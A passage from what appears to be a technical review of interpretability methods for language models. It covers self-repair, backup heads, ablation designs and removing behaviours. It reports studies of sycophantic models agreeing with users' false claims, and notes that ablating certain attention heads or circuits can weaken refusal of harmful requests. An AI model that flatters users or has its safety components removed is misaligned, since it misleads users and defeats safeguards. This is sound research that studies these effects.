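| 4 | −3 | 1.0 | +1 | 1.0 |

The average of |1 − f| over the four sizes is 0.625 for the signed ranking and 1.125 for the absolute ranking. The absolute ranking has the worse CMD even though it correctly orders the four effects by size. Adding the components in the order +2, +2, −3, +1 gives a CMD of 0.375, which is better than either. CMD is best when f stays close to 1 as the circuit grows, so a good score doesn't mean that a ranking has found the strongest supporting and opposing components.

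In practice the penalty may be small, because large circuits dominate the average. MIB measures f at ten sizes, and about 90% of the score comes from circuits with at least a tenth of the model's connections. A ranking that starts with a few strongly opposing components loses little if the supporting ones follow soon after. The weighting also means that the small circuits researchers can study by hand have little effect on CMD.

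A method's CPR and CMD scores may also describe different circuits. Zhang and Wang selected connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so a method that scores well on both has not necessarily found a single circuit that does.

The replacement value affects these comparisons too. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues report a CMD of 0.03 when attribution patching used activations from an altered prompt, 0.29 with average activations and 0.30 with optimal ablation. But they scored all the circuits by patching from altered prompts, which favors circuits found that way.

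A more direct check uses a model whose circuit is already known. Mueller and colleagues trained one for IOI and scored each method by how well it ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Measuring each connection exactly by activation patching scored only 0.28, perhaps because they used fewer prompts for this slow method, or because the effect of removing one connection does not predict the effect of removing many. Measuring each part accurately therefore does not guarantee an accurate circuit. MIB covers four models with up to 8 billion parameters, on harmless tasks such as arithmetic and school science questions.

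### Reporting whether a component supports or opposes

The following procedure would make claims about opposing components easier to check:

1. Before looking at any results, choose the readout, the replacement value and the order of subtraction. Divide the prompts into one set for finding candidates and another for testing them.
2. Screen all components on the first set with attribution patching, keeping the signs. Take candidates from both ends of the signed ranking, and add any components whose estimates have a high reliability score.
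3. Measure the candidates by activation patching on the second set. Measure some of the rejected components as well, since the screen may have missed important ones. Kramár and colleagues did this by patching random groups of the remaining components, which allowed them to put an upper limit on the largest effect they were likely to have missed.
4. Report each average effect with a confidence interval. Zhang and Wang drew 1,000 random samples of their prompts, with repeats allowed, and used the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. If the interval includes zero, the sign is uncertain.
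5. Allow for the number of components tested. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so if none of them had any effect, about 26 would still appear to be opponents at this level of confidence.
6. Give the share of prompts on which the effect was positive and the share on which it was negative, since averaging can hide opposition.
7. Repeat the measurement with a second replacement value, and look at the logits of the right and wrong answers separately. If the sign changes with the replacement value, report both results instead of calling the component supporting or opposing.

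## Separating a component's effect from the model's compensation

Suppose one head copies the right answer and adds 3 to the readout. A later head suppresses copied words and, in response to the copier, subtracts 1.5. The rest of the model adds 1, so the readout is 2.5. Ablating the copier also removes the suppressor's subtraction, so the readout falls to 1. This drop of 1.5 is only half of what the copier contributed.

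Self-repair is the gap between what a component contributes and what the model loses without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = (change in the readout) − (change in the ablated component's direct effect)

In the example, this is −1.5 − (−3) = 1.5. A very different model can give the same number. Suppose the copier still adds 3, the rest of the model subtracts 0.5, and a backup head contributes nothing until the copier is ablated, and then adds 1.5. The readout again falls from 2.5 to 1. Further ablations distinguish the two models.

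| Removed | Readout with a suppressor | Readout with a backup head |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Copier | 1 | 1 |
| Suppressor or backup head | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both | 1 | −0.5 |

This matters to anyone who wants to remove a behavior. In the model with a backup head, that head produces the answer after the copier is ablated, so the behavior will persist until the experimenter removes that head too. Nothing replaces the copier in the model with a suppressor. McGrath and colleagues describe extreme cases in which ablating a component has no effect, either because later layers always erase its output or because something else always replaces it.

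### Suppressors that relax and heads that take over

GPT-2 small does both in the IOI task. After ablating the name movers, McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) with its contribution afterwards (y). A component's share of the self-repair is then

(y − x) / (the sum of y − x over all later components)

The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together account for 39% of the model's compensation, almost all of it through copy suppression. Several backup heads that contributed little before the ablation began to favor the right name after it.

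The name movers affect backup heads and negative heads in opposite ways. Backup heads can already raise the logit of "Mary" by attending to that name, but the name movers' output makes them attend to it less. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit.

It is less clear which part of the name movers' output the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues deleted the part of the signal reaching the later heads that pointed along the unembedding direction of "Mary", and most backup heads responded much as before. A test for heads that react to the prediction of a word works for head 10.7 but could therefore miss these heads.

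Suppressors can also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has lowered a word's logit, head 11.10 in the next layer has less to suppress, so ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress the word more strongly. Ablating one opposing component may therefore understate how much it opposes an answer, just as ablating one supporting component may understate its support.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the most likely token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers also erased less, and they accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was deeper.

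For every attention layer after layer 13, later layers made up for only part of the lost effect on average, but this compensation was large enough to change which layers looked important. In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, and the two measures were poorly correlated except near the end of the model. An automated search that ranks layers by ablation alone would therefore produce a different list from one that ranks them by direct effect.

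The ability to compensate for ablation is odd, since nobody ablates a model's layers during training. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout was responsible in GPT-2 small, but Chinchilla 7B shows the effect even though it was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda favor a more general explanation, in which the residual stream holds a provisional answer and each layer tends to reduce its remaining errors. If one head fails to supply a name, a later head that can supply it will do so.

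Some evidence supports this explanation. The backup name movers copy names on ordinary text even when nothing is ablated. They also start copying names in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. But induction heads do not seem to have backups, so the explanation probably does not cover every kind of head.

### Repair on ordinary text is incomplete and noisy

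Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair occurs outside such narrow tasks. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, resample-ablated each attention head in turn, and measured the logit of the correct next token. For many heads, ablation lowered this logit, but by less than the head's direct effect. They found similar results in other models, including Llama-7B.

Self-repair varied widely around the averages. For one head in Pythia-410M, the repair was close to zero on some tokens and larger than the head's whole direct effect on others. Where it was larger, removing a head that favored the correct token raised that token's logit. Another head, 20.14, often had a substantial direct effect, but this did not predict what happened when Rushing and Nanda ablated it. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

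One mechanism turned out to be the final normalisation. In Pythia-1B, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer work in parallel, so no other component comes after the heads in the last layer. Yet ablating some of those heads still cost less than their direct effect. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, which reduces the divisor σ from its original value S to a smaller value S′. Everything that remains then counts for more:

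change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.2 to the original logit and increases the drop from removing the head to 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change matters this much because it applies to the whole logit, and the head supplied only a small part of it.

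The type of ablation affects the amount of rescaling. For head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. Resample ablation reduced σ on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99%, and zero ablation on all of them. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token, so an experimenter who relied on this test would have called the head an opponent.

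Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They capped each token's result between 0% and 100% because a few extreme values had dominated the average, and they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

In the other mechanism they identified, neurons that suppress the right token do so less after an ablation. When they ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, they looked for the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated the most. That neuron had usually been lowering the right token's logit and now lowered it less, even though the layer as a whole was raising that logit. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated the most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

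These neurons varied across prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out. Ablating a fixed list of erasing neurons would therefore be unlikely to prevent this kind of repair across prompts.

### Finding the components that take over

A backup head that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that scores based only on a component's normal activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone cannot always distinguish the two. Their method needs a set of components already known to matter, called the primary set. It then tests each remaining head as follows:

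1. Ablate the head in the intact model and measure the size of the effect.
2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate the head as well, and measure the size of the additional effect.
3. Subtract the first size from the second.

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its normal probability. Changes to likely tokens therefore count more, and adding the same amount to every logit has an effect size of zero.

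In the invented example, the backup head would score positive because ablating it matters only after the copier is gone, and the suppressor would score negative because ablating it matters only while the copier is present. Gong and colleagues use the method only to look for positive scores, but negative scores might help to find suppressors whose effect shrinks after an ablation. A positive score does not show that a head supports the right answer, because the method compares only the sizes of effects. A head that began to oppose the answer after the ablation would also score highly.

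Removing the three main name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference on IOI only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from +0.57 to +1.68. The score ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for AtP\*, the best of the attribution methods that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the model is disrupted.

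Two simpler methods did about as well. The first looks for heads that tend to be active together, without removing the name movers. It ranked a known backup first 93% of the time, but ablating the heads it chose matched the effect of ablating the known backups less closely. The second ranks heads by how much their direct contribution to "Mary" over "John" changes when the name movers are ablated. It ranked a known backup first 97% of the time, but it requires knowing the right and wrong answers in advance. Conditional co-ablation does not, which could be an advantage for behaviors without a single right answer.

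A rise in the backups' contribution does not prove that they keep the behavior going. To test this, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. This preserved the backups' normal contribution but prevented them from responding to the ablation. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the backups would have been a less specific test, because it would also have removed their normal contribution.

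The 0.57 drop is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, so other components may have compensated for the freezing. Freezing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. This is good evidence that the method finds heads that contribute to the repair, including some outside the documented list.

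Rescaling does not explain the result. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their original values, the known backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, and the ranking improved to 98%.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the scores agreed in direction with the repair measured by freezing, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads chosen by the method to an incomplete circuit for repeated text always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

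### Pinning the later components

Another way to deal with backups is to prevent them from responding. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it. Her throw makes a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, because the bottle would then have stayed intact without her throw.

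In a language model, the equivalent is to hold some later components, called witnesses, at their normal values:

effect = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

Here a is the original prompt, a′ is an altered prompt, M is the set of components under test, W is the set of witnesses and Y is the readout. The first term is the normal readout. In the second term, M takes its values from the altered prompt while W is held at its original values. The formula gives the total effect if there are no witnesses and the direct effect, apart from any change in σ, if every later component is held fixed. Holding only some of them fixed gives a measure between the two.

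Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect over many sets of witnesses, because an experimenter rarely knows which components will compensate. Without pinning, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small scored 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14, so the backups seemed much more important. With pinning, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Pinning can also put the model in a state that would not otherwise occur. In the opening example, pinning the suppressor lets us measure the copier's full effect of 3, but only because the suppressor continues to subtract 1.5 in response to a prediction that no longer exists. The result measures what the copier contributes, but a model that lost the copier would behave differently.

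Vaidyanathan and colleagues also built JuntaLearner, a search method that does not need a primary set. It repeatedly draws sets of heads, patches each set as a whole, and becomes more likely to draw the heads whose sets lowered the readout most. It starts with large sets, so a main head and its backup can be patched together, which keeps either from compensating for the other. It then shrinks the sets, which helps separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them.

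This search's running time depends on the number of training steps, not the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the search took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head individually. On two smaller models, it took two to eight times longer than individual patching.

Testing sets of heads helped in all three models, but pinning all the available witnesses during the search produced worse circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, pinning made the circuits more specific to the task but worse on two other measures. The reversal between name movers and backups therefore clearly shows what pinning measures, but it does not show that pinning generally finds better circuits.

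### Is some self-repair already there before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components already respond to a signal in the intact model, and that ablation only changes that signal. The term "backup" wrongly implies, on this view, that they act only when another component fails. In the opening example, the suppressor subtracts half of what the copier adds, so if the copier's output fell by half, the suppression should also fall by half, to −0.75. A component that works like a switch would stay the same until the copier's output dropped below some level. A complete ablation cannot distinguish these two responses because it tests only one reduction in the copier's output.

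Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They moved the core's activation in steps from its value on the statement towards its value on the partner:

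a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here, m is the average of the two values, and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's. They call λ the dose. At λ = 1, the core has its normal value. At λ = 0, it carries no information about which of the two statements is true, and at λ = −1, it has the partner's value.

At each dose, they measured what each later component contributed to the verdict. To do this, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where they had shifted the core by the same rule, and recorded how much the readout fell. They then fitted a straight line:

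contribution = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is what the component contributes without any signal from the core. A component with a positive slope γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, neuron 27.13033 contributed −5.74 (the results for true and false statements added together) with the core at its normal value, and −1.01 at λ = −1. It still opposed the right verdict at λ = −1, but much less, which would look like self-repair in an ordinary ablation.

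Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines using three doses, then used them to predict the contributions at two doses in between. The predictions were typically off by 9% of a component's range, which is good evidence that most of these components respond gradually rather than switching on at a threshold.

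The result is weaker evidence for a general law. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that many smooth curves look nearly straight over a short range, and the responses levelled off at doses beyond −1. They also chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere in these models.

The weights partly predicted which components would respond. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the direction that the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, this alignment measure has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay before an experiment.

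### What the counterweight account changes

"Counterweight" describes how a component responds to a particular signal, and "opposing" describes what it contributes in a particular setting, so a component can be a counterweight without being opposing. In the IOI task, the backup heads contributed +0.57 toward the right name before the name movers were removed, and more afterwards. Their contribution was positive throughout, but it rose when the name movers' signal fell, so the slope was negative.

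Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. This agrees well with the earlier finding that the name movers reduce the backup heads' attention to names in the intact model. The result challenges the idea that the backup heads are inactive until something fails, but not the evidence that they compensate for the failure. The freezing test gives the same result whether the heads switch on or respond gradually.

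A slope also doesn't identify a mechanism, because a head that shifts its attention and a neuron that erases less could have identical slopes. Ahmad and colleagues' results fit the conclusion that several mechanisms share a similar pattern of response, although three of the ten IOI heads did not fit that pattern. This conclusion is more modest than their own, since they present their account as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely.

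The account does offer a plausible reason for the noise in earlier measurements. Replacing the core's activation with any value v is equivalent to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero has opposite effects on the two statements. The dose is −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on the false statement, which doubles it. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can still be large when the two activations are nearly equal, which makes Δ small.

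This may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test it on ordinary text, where most prompts have no natural partner. Doses as large as ±2 are also outside the range where they showed a straight-line relationship.

The two studies also disagree about rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it, compared with the earlier estimate of about 30%. The difference may be due to the interventions, since deleting a whole head tends to shorten the residual stream vector, while giving a neuron its value from another prompt does not necessarily shorten it.

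### Choosing a design

The designs are suited to different questions, and those that need less compute are often enough. In the table, a run means passing one set of prompts through the model.

| Question | Design | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What does a component contribute directly? | Read its contribution off the sum, with σ fixed | One run for all components |
| How much does the model lose without it? | Ordinary ablation | One run per component, plus a normal run |
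| How much of the compensation is rescaling? | Repeat the ablation with σ frozen | One more run per component |
| Which later components changed? | Compare their direct contributions before and after the ablation | No extra runs |
| Which components matter only once a known set is gone? | Conditional co-ablation | Two runs per candidate, plus two shared runs |
| Does a particular group carry the repair? | Ablate the known set and freeze the group at its normal outputs | One more run per group |
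| What does a component do if chosen later components cannot respond? | Witness pinning | One run per choice of witnesses |
| Which sets matter when no main set is known? | JuntaLearner | A fixed training budget, mainly worthwhile in larger models |
| Does a component respond gradually or switch on? | Several doses between matched prompts | Further runs for every component at every dose |

Conditional co-ablation of the 141 heads outside the primary set takes 284 runs for GPT-2 small, and the same method would take about 2,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing direct contributions before and after an ablation takes much less compute and can narrow the list of candidates first, although it would miss a component that compensates by changing what later components do.

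Researchers have tried these designs only on harmless material, such as names, simple facts and ordinary web text, and mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A dangerous capability may involve long answers instead of a single token, which gives the model many more chances to compensate. If ablating a component hardly reduces a dangerous answer, the experimenter should look for backups before concluding that the component was unimportant. A freezing test on complete answers would be more informative than one on only the first token.

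## Choosing what to ablate to remove a behavior

Suppose three components contribute +3, +1 and −2 to an unwanted behavior, giving a readout of 2. If their effects simply add up, the outcome of an ablation depends on how the experimenter chooses the targets:

| Components removed | Contributions left | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3, +1, −2 | 2 |
| The two largest, ignoring sign | +1 | 1 |
| The two supporting components | −2 | −2 |
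| The opposing component | +3, +1 | 4 |

Ablating the two components with the largest absolute contributions removes the strongest supporter (+3) and the only opponent (−2), so half of the behavior remains. Removing the +3 component alone lowers the readout to −1, and then removing the opponent raises it to +1. Removing both supporters lowers the readout the most, to −2, but that is not necessarily better than 0. If the behavior is agreeing with users, a model with only the opposing component left might contradict users who are right.

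### When the largest effects come from opponents

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the attention heads of Gemma-2-2B by how much their output differed between prompts where the user was wrong and prompts where the user was right, regardless of how that difference affected the answer. A second ranking used true and false statements with no user opinion, and 13 heads were in the top 15 of both rankings.

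Setting the output of these shared heads to zero raised the rate at which the model agreed with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to carry a signal that a claim is wrong, and without it the model defers to the user more often. Someone who mistook them for "sycophancy heads" and deleted them to make the model more honest would have nearly tripled its sycophancy.

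The result depends on model size and the type of ablation. Pandey found no clear effect from mean-ablating the corresponding heads in 70-billion-parameter models, and attributes this to redundancy. But removing what the paper calls the sycophancy direction from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B made the model more sycophantic, raising its agreement with false claims by 27 percentage points. The paper uses that name because the direction separates prompts with wrong opinions from prompts with correct ones.

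Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing heads based on the effect of ablating each candidate separately. They ranked the heads by how much the model's accuracy rose when the user stated a wrong opinion, provided that accuracy held up when the user stated no opinion. They then removed the heads cumulatively in that order.

A patching score would have been a less reliable guide, because heads in the later layers also had large effects on the sycophantic answer. To find out what those heads do, Chen and colleagues ran a control with no opinion in it, swapping the letters attached to the right answer and a wrong one so that changing letters was correct. In the later layers, the heads' effects in this control had a correlation of 0.85 with their effects on sycophancy. These heads seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give, so removing them would probably damage ordinary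 answers too. The correlation was only 0.26 in the earlier layers, which contain the heads that carry the user's opinion.

The right targets also depend on how the user applies pressure. Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, but only four did when the user asked whether the model was sure. An ablation that works on one kind of sycophancy may therefore leave another largely intact.

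### Toxic and anti-toxic neurons

Yang and colleagues show why a list of components that promote a behavior can be a poor list of components to delete. In their study, the neurons most aligned with toxicity explained at most a quarter of what DPO achieved. To find the rest, they gave four models 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and calculated how training changed each neuron's contribution:

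change = (m_before · v_before − m_after · v_after) · w

Here m is the neuron's average activation, v is the vector it writes, and w is a toxicity direction scaled to length 1. A positive change means the neuron moved the model away from toxicity. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons did this, and the rest moved it toward toxicity.

An anti-toxic neuron is one whose vector points away from toxicity. Reversing the vectors of some of these neurons gives directions that promote swear words and insults. Because a negative activation reverses a neuron's effect, Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that had moved the model away from toxicity into four groups:

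| Group | Vector points | Activation before DPO | Role before DPO | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP↓ | Towards toxicity | Positive | Supports toxicity | Weakens the support |
| AN↓ | Away from toxicity | Negative | Supports toxicity | Weakens the support |
| TN↓ | Towards toxicity | Negative | Opposes toxicity | Strengthens the opposition |
| AP↓ | Away from toxicity | Positive | Opposes toxicity | Strengthens the opposition |

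They then set each group's neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, adding one group at a time. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with toxicity scored by an automatic classifier.

| Neurons set to their post-DPO activations | Toxicity | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0% |
| 7 neurons that clearly promote toxic words | 0.491 | 2% |
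| 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity | 0.488 | 3% |
| TP↓ | 0.488 | 3% |
| TP↓ and AN↓ | 0.465 | 12% |
| TP↓, AN↓ and TN↓ | 0.391 | 41% |
| All four groups | 0.278 | 85% |
| All neurons that moved towards toxicity | 0.536 | −16% |
| Full DPO training | 0.241 | 100% |

Together, the four groups reproduced 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, and more than 100% in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B. Yang and colleagues think the groups can reduce toxicity more than DPO does because they exclude the neurons that training moved towards toxicity.

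In Llama, weakening the supporting neurons accounted for only 12% of the reduction, and most of the rest came after strengthening the opposing neurons as well. Ablation can remove support for a behavior but cannot strengthen the opposition to it. This may limit ablation less in other models, since weakening the supporters alone reproduced 62% of the reduction in Gemma-2-2B and 98% in GPT-2 medium. The order of the groups could also matter, because Yang and colleagues tested only TP↓ by itself.

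Yang and colleagues did not test deleting the toxic neurons, which is a different intervention from setting them to their post-DPO values. Their measurements suggest that deleting some of these neurons could increase toxicity. If a neuron's vector has a toxicity component of +2 and its activation is −0.1, it contributes −0.2, so setting the activation to zero makes the output slightly more toxic. In GPT-2 medium, most of the 100 neurons most aligned with toxicity had slightly negative average activations, both before and after training.

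The four groups describe what DPO did better than they explain how it did it. Yang and colleagues selected neurons by whether their contribution fell, so copying those changes unsurprisingly lowered toxicity. Across all neurons, the change in activation had almost no correlation with how toxic the neuron's vector was (0.001 to 0.004). The experiment does establish that the reduction was spread thinly over a very large number of neurons, with about 240,000 in the four groups in Llama.

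Small changes across many neurons can also work without training. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of Llama's neurons by 1%, lowering those of toxic neurons and raising those of anti-toxic ones. This matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241. However, the model's text matched reference sentences from Wikipedia less well, with that score falling from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

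### Removing several heads together

Backups and other interactions can also mislead anyone who chooses components one at a time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured for a single component includes its interactions with others, so the components with the highest individual scores may not be the combination that matters.

Jain and colleagues compared separate and joint ablation in their study of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B-it. They measured the KL divergence that each ablation caused, and calculated

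ratio = (divergence from removing the heads together) / (sum of the divergences from removing each alone)

For the six heads they singled out, this ratio was between 0.17 and 0.24 across the three styles of sycophancy, and they conclude that the heads compensate for one another almost entirely. With ten heads, the ratio rose to 0.96 for the warm, harmony-seeking style, 1.27 for the conflict-avoiding style and 1.48 for the flattering one. But removing all ten had at most 4.4% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer, so none of these ablations would come close to removing the behavior.

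KL divergence measures how much the predictions change but not in which direction, so a second explanation is possible. Suppose one head raises the logit of an agreeable reply by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Removing either head changes the predictions, but removing both leaves them unchanged, so the ratio is 0. Two heads that cancel out would therefore look the same as two heads that back each other up.

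A ratio above 1 is ambiguous too. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads push the logits equally far in the same direction, removing both changes the logits twice as much as removing one and roughly quadruples the divergence, so the ratio is about 2 even though the effects simply add. Jain and colleagues found a ratio of 1.74 for heads 22.9 and 22.3 and took this as a sign that they work together, but the heads may just push the logits in the same direction. Repeating the joint ablations with a signed measure, such as the log-probability of an agreeable reply minus that of a critical one, would help separate these explanations.

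One of their results is still a good argument for ablation. Removing head 30.7 had the most specific effect on sycophancy of any head they tested, yet the head was not unusual on any of their six measures of attention and output. Head 26.12's attention changed more than any other head's when the model was sycophantic, but removing it made almost no difference.

### Necessary and sufficient circuits

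Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, looked for the circuits behind refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their circuits consist of edges, which are the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. They measured faithfulness, which shows how much of the behavior a circuit can produce alone, and necessity:

N = (m(model) − m(without circuit)) / (m(model) − m(altered))

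As before, m is the readout. "Altered" means every edge carries activations from a run in which the behavior is weak or absent. Necessity is 100% if replacing only the circuit's activations has the same effect as replacing all of them.

| Circuit | Edges | Faithfulness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the input to a refusal direction in the middle of the model | 699 | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Refusal, from input to output | 10,699 | 85.6% | 99.7% |
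| Sycophancy, from input to output | 9,776 | 16.9% | 101.1% |
| Sycophancy, from input to output | 99,979 | 76.8% | 100.2% |

The smaller sycophancy circuit is necessary but far from sufficient for sycophancy. When the model wrote its own answers, an AI judge gave it an average sycophancy score of 82.0. Removing the circuit lowered the score to 20.4, about the same as instructing the model not to be sycophantic. Keeping only the circuit gave a score of 27.4, so the circuit could not produce much sycophancy without the rest of the model.

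A necessary circuit may be enough for someone who only wants to stop a behavior. Treating it as the whole mechanism would be a mistake, because the parts left behind might produce the behavior again under other conditions. The 20.4 is also somewhat uncertain, because Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did not remove a random circuit of the same size for comparison. They made that comparison for a set of only 50 edges. Removing those edges lowered the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while removing a random set lowered it to 72.0, so most of that drop was specific to the chosen edges.

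The refusal results show the opposite risk, that two circuits can look equally good when tested only for necessity. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared the 10,699-edge circuit with another of the same size found by a more direct search. Removing either one almost eliminated refusal. But the model still refused 90.6% of harmful requests when they kept only the first circuit, compared with 51.6% when they kept only the second.

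Removing a single direction reduced sycophancy less than removing the circuit did. A direction can be useful for controlling a behavior even if it accounts for less than a third of it. Replacing only the sycophancy direction in one layer with its value from a non-sycophantic run reduced the model's preference for sycophantic answers over normal ones by 29.7%. Replacing everything in the layer except that direction reduced the preference by 48.5%, and replacing the layer's whole state reduced it by 80.8%.

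### Kill and net

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same calculation as necessity to sets of attention heads and call the result kill:

kill = (m(model) − m(without the set)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

"Nothing" again means the model with every candidate component ablated. In the example that opened this section, m(model) is 2 and m(nothing) is 0. Ablating the two largest components gives a kill of 0.5, ablating the supporters gives 2, and ablating the opponent gives −1. A negative kill means the ablation strengthened the behavior.

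A high kill can also come from breaking something that the model needs for everything. Net subtracts the damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill on the target task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

Suppose removing a set of heads gives a kill of 0.8 on the target and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks. The −0.2 counts as 0, so the average damage is 0.1 and the net is 0.7.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested rankings of attention heads on five harmless tasks, including IOI and two-digit addition, in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They removed between 1 and about 25 of the top-ranked heads and averaged the results, giving smaller sets more weight. The table compares signed and absolute rankings.

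| Method | Kill, signed | Kill, absolute | Net, signed | Net, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each head exactly | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Attribution patching averaged over several steps | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Keeping the signs improved every score and made more difference than the choice between exact patching and JuntaLearner, the paper's own search method. JuntaLearner scored 0.65 for kill and 0.48 for net with one group of settings per model. In the worst combination of model and task, attribution patching with absolute scores had a kill of −0.07, meaning that removing the heads it ranked highest slightly strengthened the behavior on average.

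A method can score well on kill and badly on net. In Qwen3-1.7B, the signed version of the third method matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net was negative on three of them. It tended to select the same heads for every task, which suggests that the model uses those heads for many things. The usual summaries of faithfulness, CPR and CMD, would not have revealed this problem because they measure what a circuit can do, not what removing it damages.

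Net only measures damage to the tasks in the comparison. For example, the cancellers in Pythia-410M support the right answer on antonyms, so removing them would look harmless unless someone tested that task. Net also caps kill at 1, so an ablation gets no extra credit or penalty for reversing the target behavior instead of just removing it.

### Opposing components as safeguards

When the unwanted behavior is producing harmful text, the components that oppose it may be the model's safeguards. Deleting the most important components without checking whether they promote or oppose the behavior can therefore make the model less safe. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that removing even one of certain attention heads can weaken a model's safety. Anyone who removes components for another reason, such as to make a model smaller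 or less sycophantic, should check that it still refuses harmful requests.

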